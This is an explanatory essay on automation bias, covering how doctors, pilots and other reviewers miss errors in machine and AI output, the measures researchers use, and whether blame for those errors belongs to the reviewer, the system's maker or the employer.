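# Automation bias and operator training: why people who review AI output miss its errors

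## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It now concerns anyone who must check a computer's suggestions before acting on them. Such checking is a growing part of the job in medicine, where the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output.

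Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print a diagnosis beside their tracing of the heart's electrical activity. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) describes an experiment that Southern published in 2009 with hospital residents, who are doctors still in training. Of the 56 residents who saw a tracing with a wrong computer diagnosis, 17 mistakenly recommended urgent revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Of the 49 who saw the tracing without that diagnosis, 5 made the same mistake. The second group is needed for comparison because some of the 17 would presumably have made the mistake without the computer's diagnosis.

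The same kind of error also affects patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to drugs the patient did not need.

The reviewer (older papers say "operator") is the person who sees the output and makes or approves the decision. A reviewer who acts on wrong output, such as a resident who recommends the procedure because of the printout, makes a commission error. An omission error occurs when the reviewer misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data-protection law, describes a study in which doctors reading mammograms failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed. When an image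 was ambiguous, they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance.

Automation complacency is a related problem in which people poorly monitor a machine that has usually been right. Researchers have not always distinguished the two. Roughly, complacency concerns whether the reviewer looks at all, while automation bias concerns how the reviewer uses the available evidence. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds two conditions to a heavy task load, a machine with a good record and the end of a shift. A commission error points fairly clearly to bias, since the machine's output has just drawn the reviewer's attention, but an omission error could come from either.

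Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Researchers call under-reliance algorithm aversion when it becomes a settled attitude. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means accepting or checking each output according to how likely it is to be right. These terms describe outcomes without specifying their causes. A reviewer can accept a wrong output after carefully examining evidence that happened to support it, and it would be odd to call that a bias.

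### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias grew out of the automation of airliners. Flight computers had taken over fuel planning, navigation and fault detection, largely because investigators traced so many accidents to human error. Mosier and Skitka introduced the idea in a 1996 book chapter. Mosier and her colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, still quotes that definition. On this account, the pilot follows the aid as a rule of thumb instead of looking for information.

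Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave a wider list of ways people use automation badly. They called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and added "abuse", which Goddard defines as the improper application of the aid. Abuse seems to be the fault of whoever decided to introduce the aid rather than the person using it.

The experiments that established the idea of automation bias used simulators. In one, described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, 80 undergraduates each "flew" eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka told these students that the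 aid could fail but that their other instruments never would.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though gauges and a map that they knew to be accurate contradicted the aid. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. By subtraction, the aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

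These students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%. Telling people that machines fail may therefore not be enough to prevent automation bias. However, the participants were students earning course credit, and the balance between omission and commission errors varies from one experiment to another. A 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, which Goddard cites, found omission errors at 55% of opportunities and no commission errors.

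The equivalent aid in medicine is clinical decision support, software that suggests a diagnosis, a prescription or a warning. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research across fields, focusing on healthcare. The review covered 74 papers, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. They judged the effect fairly robust across fields. They also noted that most studies found better performance with decision support, and that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it could introduce. One weakness of the evidence, which Goddard sets out in her thesis, is that few of the studies were designed to look for automation bias. Most found it by chance while testing whether the software helped. Far more research dealt with clinicians who ignored their software than with those who relied on it too much.

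Researchers have since applied the concept to general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves. According to the report, people follow wrong advice because they overlook cues that signal an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. It attributes both to a human preference for mental shortcuts. Its main new evidence is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they held a more favourable attitude to AI. Whether errors get corrected therefore depends on the task's designer as well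 as the reviewer, since the design at least partly determines how much effort a correction takes.

Bengio and colleagues are cautious about the size of the effect, which seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Researchers have little access to records of how people use chatbots, and long-term studies are scarce. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, could make the bias worse because their fluent prose sounds confident whether or not it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

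### What the measures can show

A simple way to test for automation bias is to compare a reviewer's accuracy when the AI output is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Much of the striking evidence comes from this comparison. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, for example, radiologists at every level of experience did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Such a gap does not by itself prove bias, because the cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. If a scan is too blurred for the AI to read correctly, a radiologist might misread it even without seeing the AI's suggestion.

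An unaided comparison group shows how often people would make wrong decisions without the automated output. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies that had such a group, three on ECGs and one on drug infusion orders. Participants shown wrong output made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 instances (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for participants without the output. The pooled estimate was that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). On these figures, the bias is real, but most of the wrong decisions would have happened without it.

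Another method records the reviewer's judgement before and after they see the output. A change from a correct judgement to a wrong one is called a negative consultation. Goddard regards this as the clearest measure of automation bias because it excludes cases in which the reviewer was already wrong before seeing the output. In the four studies she found with comparable designs, negative consultations made up between 6% and 11% of cases. One of the four, by Friedman and colleagues in 1999, tested two diagnostic programs. Consulting a program added the correct diagnosis to the doctor's list in 12% of cases and removed it in 6%.

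The method depends entirely on the recorded first judgement, and it still needs a comparison group, which those four studies lacked, because people can change their minds on a second look. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. About 7% of the assessments were negative consultations. Two weeks is long enough for experts to forget the images, as intended, but they could also have judged the same patch a little differently after that time. A group that read the patches twice without the AI would have shown how many of those reversals happen anyway.

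Another drawback of asking for a first judgement is that it makes reviewers examine the case before they see the AI's output. A radiologist who has already searched the whole scan is unlikely to commit an omission error out of complacency. In many workplaces, however, the output is on the screen from the start, so these experiments probably understate the errors of a reviewer who never forms an independent view. The design is nonetheless standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this design and only four showed the output from the outset, with some doing both.

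Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the reviewer moves. The weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the initial estimate, A the machine's advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Zero means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it outright. The formula breaks down when the first estimate equals the advice, since the denominator is then zero. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model built on the same idea and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more under time pressure. Whether that is too much is a separate matter. As they point out, splitting the difference is generally rational when the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, and people in other experiments move only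 about 30% of the way. A high weight becomes evidence of bias only alongside some measure of how good the advice was.

### Two hundred cases

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A reader diagnoses 200 cases, recording a diagnosis for each before seeing the machine's. The machine is wrong in 20 cases. The reader is initially right in 16 of those, but switches to the machine's wrong answer in 6 of the 16. In the other 180 cases, the reader is initially wrong in 30 and corrects 24 of them after seeing the machine's output. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible combinations of first judgement, output and final decision. Assuming the reader changes no other answers, the 200 cases fall into these combinations as follows.

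| First judgement | Machine's output | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 150 | Agreement |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Machine corrects reader |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | Reader resists the error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Negative consultation |
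| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Both wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Reader recovers unprompted |

With the machine's help, the reader's correct answers rise from 166 (83%) to 184 (92%). But 6 patients now have a wrong diagnosis who would have had a correct one without the machine. Bias and net benefit coexist here, as they did for Skitka's students, and the 6 errors aren't visible in the overall accuracy. The machine alone would have scored 180, so human review adds a net 4 correct answers: the reader catches 10 of the machine's errors but rejects 6 of its correct answers.

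The other measures give very different impressions of the same reader. Accuracy is 97% when the output is right and 50% when it is wrong, but only 30 points of that 47-point gap can be attributed to the machine, because the reader's unaided accuracy on the 20 difficult cases was 80%. A count of over-reliance that includes every wrong output the reader ended up agreeing with would be 10, although the reader's first judgement was already wrong in four of those cases. A count of how often the reader switched would be 30, but it would not show that 24 of those switches were improvements. To separate these effects, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023, which half the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use. Relative AI reliance is the share of the reader's correctable mistakes that the machine corrected (24 of 30, or 80%). Relative self-reliance is the share of correct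 first judgements that the reader kept after seeing a wrong output (10 of 16, or 63%).

Even the negative consultation rate depends on the denominator. Six cases are 3% of all cases, 30% of those with wrong output, and 38% of those with wrong output where the reader's own answer was correct at first. Published rates usually divide by all cases, which makes them look small. Goddard tested 26 family doctors on 20 prescribing scenarios each, with wrong advice in 6 of the 20. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but 5.2% of the 520 cases (about 27) went from right to wrong. If the advice was wrong in all of them, they make up roughly 17% of the cases with wrong advice. Most earlier studies can't be converted this way because, as Goddard complains, they rarely reported how accurate the software was.

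The 200 cases also show why counting harm is easier than assigning blame for it. Excluding the four cases in which both were wrong, the reader and the machine disagree in 46, and the machine is right in 30 of those, or 65%. A reader who knew only this would do well to defer to the machine, but would be wrong in the other 16 cases. The count of six harmful switches therefore does not show whether the reader stopped thinking or followed a sensible policy with nothing on the screen to mark these cases as exceptions.

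### Where to look for the failure

Real cases add further possible causes of error. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the use of ChatGPT in perioperative medicine, describes a team that asked the model about a patient on a blood thinner without mentioning that the dose was the low one used to prevent clots, not the higher one used to treat them. The model cited studies of patients on the higher dose. The team concluded that the patient should continue the medication unchanged and did not need a filter in the vein to catch clots. Consultants then noticed the discrepancy. An investigator could fault the model for not asking about the dose or the team for leaving it out, and could also ask whether anyone had taught the team that such a system works only from what they type, and how much time they had.

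*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Assigning responsibility requires dividing the user category further, because a person who was never taught to check differs from one who knew how and did not bother, and the test in negligence law is only what a reasonably competent professional would have done. When a wrong output gets through, the failure may lie in the output itself, what the reviewer could see, what the reviewer had been taught, the care the reviewer took, or the working conditions.

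## The view that the reviewer is at fault

Organisations ask people to review the advice machines give because every such machine is sometimes wrong. A wrong diagnosis on a screen harms nobody until someone acts on it. A reviewer who had evidence against the output and did not use it was the last person who could have prevented the harm. On this view, the reviewer is therefore the proximate cause of the harm, the legal term for a cause close enough to a harm to carry responsibility for it.

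The argument is strongest when the reviewer can see the contrary evidence. In Southern's ECG experiment, the wrong diagnosis was printed beside the tracing that contradicted it. Few of the residents who saw only the tracing made the mistake, so most of those who followed the printout could presumably have read the tracing correctly. The machine's maker had never seen the patient, and the hospital relied on its doctors to read the tracing. Someone who holds this view can add that review serves little purpose if reviewers aren't held responsible for errors they could see.

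The last person in a chain of causes is rarely the only one at fault. Anyone who blames the reviewer needs a reason to think the reviewer could have done better under those working conditions, and also needs to say what the reviewer did wrong, because "reviewer error" covers three failures that call for different evidence.

### Missing information, lack of training and carelessness

A reviewer may not have obtained or read available information, as when a doctor accepts a suggested drug without opening the patient's allergy record. Computer logs can show which records the doctor opened, and eye-tracking can show where they looked. Another test is to show reviewers the information directly. If their errors then disappear, they were able to judge the output but had not looked at what they needed.

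An untrained reviewer may look at everything and still not recognise that the output is wrong, or may not know how this kind of machine fails. Missed errors suggest a lack of training if they persist when reviewers have all the information and plenty of time, but become rarer after instruction. Much of the blame then falls on whoever assigned the work, although a professional who takes on a task beyond their competence is also partly to blame.

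Carelessness means that the reviewer knew how to check, had the means to do so, and didn't. It is the most serious accusation and the hardest to prove. Proving it requires evidence that similar people get the same cases right without the machine, that the reviewer knew the machine could be wrong, and that errors fall when the reviewer has something to lose. Even then, a heavy workload could be the real cause.

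The three can be hard to tell apart. A doctor who doesn't open the allergy record may not have bothered, or may never have learned that the software ignores allergies.

### Students with the right answer on the screen

The flight-simulator experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 meets several of these conditions. Students who worked without the automated aid caught almost all of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other group, so reading the gauges was easy. Students with the aid missed far more of these events and followed most of its wrong instructions, although they knew it could fail and had the correct information on the same screen.

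On a questionnaire afterwards, some students agreed that the aid had let them "off-load" responsibility for the task. The more strongly they agreed, the more wrong instructions they had obeyed (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match) and the more events they had missed (0.44). This suggests carelessness, but the analysis covers only 39 students, and because they answered after the flights, they may have been describing what they did rather than why. They also reported putting in as much effort as the students without the aid, so if they were careless, they seem not to have been aware of it.

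Skitka then used written scenarios to find out whether people see contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. She wrote 18 versions, varying the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport. The students generally went with the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their answers averaged 0.01. Answers to similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station also averaged close to zero.

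Skitka concluded that the simulator students had probably failed to look at the gauges before acting. If so, they lacked information, and it is easy to blame the reviewer for that, since the students only had to glance at another part of the screen. But the scenarios also differed from the simulator in that students had no joystick to handle and had exact reliability figures, which people at work seldom have. People can also glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

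The power-station scenario suggests another explanation for some of the commission errors. Students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, whether that was the computer or the gauges, especially when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. In the simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were always to act. Students may therefore have obeyed them partly because they preferred to act when in doubt, whatever the source of the advice.

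In another simulator experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that they must. She told a third group the same as the second, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction. Neither the prompt nor a second crew member made a significant difference. The first group obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. The second obeyed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. The third obeyed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

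Lack of training therefore explains some of the commission errors, and reminding people of their duty works less well than explaining how people fail at it. But even the students with the most thorough training followed 43% of the wrong instructions. There is a reasonably good case for calling this carelessness, although the students had only course credit at stake.

Professional pilots have more training and take the task more seriously. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a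 fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

These pilots had the information and knew the rule but did not follow it, which closely fits the usual meaning of carelessness. Yet nearly all of them did the same thing, so it is hard to argue that any one of them fell below the standard of a reasonably competent professional. Another study that Aviation Today mentions suggests that the equipment also matters. In it, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

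### Making people answer for their decisions

If carelessness is the problem, people who expect to answer for their decisions should make fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people. Those who felt accountable were less prone to automation bias.

However, an employer cannot simply make people feel accountable. Mosier and colleagues tried to do so with airline pilots in a simulator study, but the pilots' performance did not change significantly. They later compared the pilots and found that those who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Airline pilots also already answer for their mistakes every working day, so the experiment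 may have added little to the accountability they felt.

This evidence is mixed on whether the reviewer is at fault. It suggests that some pilots check more carefully than others doing the same job, which is a reason to hold the less careful ones to a higher standard. It gives less reason to expect that the threat of blame would make them more careful.

### Cognitive surrender

The aviation studies used aids that gave short instructions. Chatbots also give reasons, which a reader could check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what people do with those reasons in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant faced seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's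 first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, the 121 people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. The 238 people with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

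The press has reported that people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% or about 73% of the time. The higher figure (79.8%) comes from the first experiment alone, and the lower (73.2%) from all three combined. Both exclude puzzles on which the participant never opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

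Even that overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was one that people often reach by themselves. Access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it had no effect on people who left it closed, that means about 27 extra errors for every 100 times someone consulted it and it was wrong. In the other 50 or so cases where they followed its wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

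Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. They infer it from people's answers, so someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as having surrendered. Participants in the first experiment got no feedback that could have shown them the chatbot was wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is usually better can be sensible.

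Their data on individual differences help separate the possible causes. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a person followed it rather than overriding it with the right answer rose more than fourfold for each standard deviation of trust in AI. The odds fell by 63% for each standard deviation on a short reasoning test, and by 54% for each standard deviation on a scale of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Of these traits, only enjoyment of effortful thinking is close to diligence. Misplaced trust is a mistaken belief that instruction might correct, and it would be unfair to call someone careless for scoring poorly on a reasoning test. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, draw a related distinction between accounts of the bias based on mental shortcuts and those based on overtrust.

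Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A reviewer who checks only when something feels wrong would therefore have had little warning of the errors. This explains the failure to check, but it excuses the reviewer only if nobody had warned them that the feeling is unreliable.

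### What money and feedback change

Shaw and Nave's third experiment is the most direct test of carelessness. Of 450 participants, about half earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Every participant also did one puzzle without the chatbot, as a baseline. The group with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of it.

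| Percentage of puzzles answered correctly | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Rewards and feedback cut errors, but much of the improvement came from people trying harder at puzzles in general. The table shows that accuracy rose by 14.8 points when the chatbot was wrong and by 21.8 points without any chatbot. This makes it harder to conclude that carelessness had caused the errors that rewards and feedback removed. The damage done by wrong advice, measured against working alone, did not shrink. It was 11.7 points in the control group and 18.7 in the rewarded group, although the baseline rests on one puzzle per person and the difference between those two gaps could easily be chance. Motivated people would have solved more puzzles alone,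 so wrong advice could spoil more correct answers.

The experiment also combined a reward, which gives people a reason to check, with feedback, which shows them that the chatbot has just misled them. If the feedback produced most of the effect, the control group's problem was partly a lack of information.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested financial incentives without that kind of feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the third round of experiments, with 843 participants, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this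 before every question.

When no money was at stake, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without a chatbot and 11% with one. With money at stake, the figures were 27% and 16%. The money had no detectable effect on people working alone, but it closed about a third of the gap between the two groups. People with the chatbot also consulted it less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. In this study, some of the harm from wrong advice seems to come from insufficient care. The stake was only ten cents, and a larger one might have closed more of the gap.

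The remaining two-thirds is harder to attribute to a lack of effort by the participants. They could not watch the film again, so they had little except memory to check the chatbot against, but they could still admit that they didn't know. When money was at stake, people without the chatbot did so on 41% of questions, and people with it on only 8%. In the last experiment the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar (39% and 7%). Seeing a plausible answer seems to remove the doubt that would have led people to admit they didn't know, and a modest penalty for being wrong restores little of that doubt.

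Lack of time can produce errors even in people who are willing to check. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed a chatbot's wrong advice about as often as people with no limit (72.3% against 74.6%). But when they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less often than people with no limit. Those who distrusted the chatbot often didn't have enough time to solve the puzzle themselves.

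### From error rates to a harmed patient

Mistakes on puzzles or film trivia don't hurt anyone. The closest medical evidence is the atrial fibrillation study that *Black Box Warning* describes, in which some patients received drugs they did not need. Those patients were harmed, or at least put at risk, and the clinicians could have examined the tracings. But the result alone does not show whether the clinicians failed to look, could not read the rhythm, or knew better but were in a hurry. It describes a group, which is far from enough to establish that any one clinician was at fault.

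Even when an experiment is sound, it is difficult to apply a group result to an individual. Judging by the comparison group in Southern's experiment, about six of the 17 residents who recommended the unnecessary procedure after seeing the wrong printout would have done so anyway, and no one can tell which six. If one of the 17 had made this mistake with a real patient, the odds on this evidence would be roughly two to one that the printout caused it.

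An inquiry into a single case would need better evidence, such as a log of what the doctor opened, their training record and how much time they had. If the AI output was not on the screen from the start, the evidence could also include a diagnosis the doctor wrote down before seeing it.

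## The view that the machine or the employer is at fault

Some people blame the machine or the employer when a reviewer misses an error. They make two arguments. The first is that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the fault lies with whoever supplied it. The second is that employers give reviewers a job at which people predictably fail. If almost anyone in a doctor's place would have made the same mistake, an inquiry could examine that doctor's log and training record thoroughly and still miss the cause.

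### A mistaken machine and a mistaken colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026), replying in *NEJM AI* to a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, object to the term "automation bias". They argue that the effect it describes resembles that of a mistaken colleague. For example, a junior doctor might agree with a senior one that an X-ray shows pneumonia and miss a collapsed lung. Nobody would blame that error on the junior's attitude to machines. If a computer's wrong suggestion does the same harm, the cause may simply be that the suggestion was wrong.

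If this argument is right, the same wrong advice should do as much harm when it is attributed to a human. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already tested this in *Do as AI say*. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case history and a piece of advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing as well as experts.

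Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were about 38 points more accurate. Wrong advice was assigned to cases at random, so those cases were no harder than the rest. But every doctor received advice, so the gap combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. The scoring was also lenient, because a doctor who rejected wrong advice got credit even if their own diagnosis was wrong too.

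The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. The researchers estimated that correct advice multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 11 for radiologists and 7 for the other doctors. Switching the label changed the odds by a factor of about 1.4, which could be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a factor of two, so the source may still matter, but it clearly mattered much less than whether the advice was right.

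Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when they thought a machine had produced it, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their diagnoses. A reviewer's stated scepticism about AI is therefore poor evidence that they resist its errors. Confidence was a slightly better guide, because doctors in both groups felt less sure of their wrong diagnoses than of their right ones. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, by contrast, people's confidence barely changed when the chatbot was wrong.

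Gaube and colleagues also looked at individual doctors, calling them "susceptible" if they got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong, as 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors did. Another 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others got both right. These results give little reason to think that some doctors were much more careful than others, and two cases per doctor are too few to show such a difference. Radiologists got about half of the wrongly advised cases wrong overall. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error each time, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right, which is close to what happened. The same calculation for the other doctors predicts 39% and 14%.

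The experiment is a limited test of Zwaan and colleagues' claim. It took 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short for complacency to set in. The two sources also had equal credentials, whereas people at work may believe the machine is better or worse than their colleagues. The label may matter more in other fields, since AI advice sways investors more than human advice does.

Even if the source made no difference, the reviewer could still be at fault. A doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis without looking at the X-ray is careless too. The experiment undermines the idea that reviewers are especially inclined to trust machines, and therefore any remedy that consists of telling them to distrust AI.

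One difference between machines and colleagues may be when they give advice. Gaube et al. point out that doctors usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer first. The doctor may then look for signs that confirm the answer instead of examining the whole image. The hospital or the software's maker decides the order, so they share the fault if that order causes errors.

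### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that the job itself was at fault. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated these plants partly because they considered people unreliable, yet they left people to monitor the machine and to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate.

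People are bad at that kind of watching. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can replace the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

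Judging the machine's decisions is even harder, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". An employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Operators' skills fade with disuse, but emergencies demand more skill than routine work. Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. An employer who introduced the machine to save on labour is unlikely to want to make that investment.

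Her paper also gives a reason to keep people involved. Written procedures cannot cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps, and she found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her argument, criticises human factors specialists for treating variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it.

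The half-hour limit concerns waiting for a rare signal, so it does not apply directly to most reviewers of AI output. A radiologist or loan officer has a case to decide every few minutes. Bainbridge's point about judgement applies more closely to them. A loan officer who cannot reconstruct how a model weighed hundreds of factors can check only whether its answer seems plausible, as many wrong answers do.

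### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the term for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of how much water was left in the system, so they inferred it from a tank that remained full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines attributed the accident to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who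 had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her account of Air France Flight 447 shows how certification rules can produce the same result. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No rule covered the pilot and autopilot as a combined system, so the failure could only be classed as the pilots' error.

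Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses because the screen indicated that no dose had been delivered. The manufacturer was blamed. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault and because investigators had spent months on the case before the press reported it.

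Elish's most recent example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to take over if anything went wrong. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years' probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

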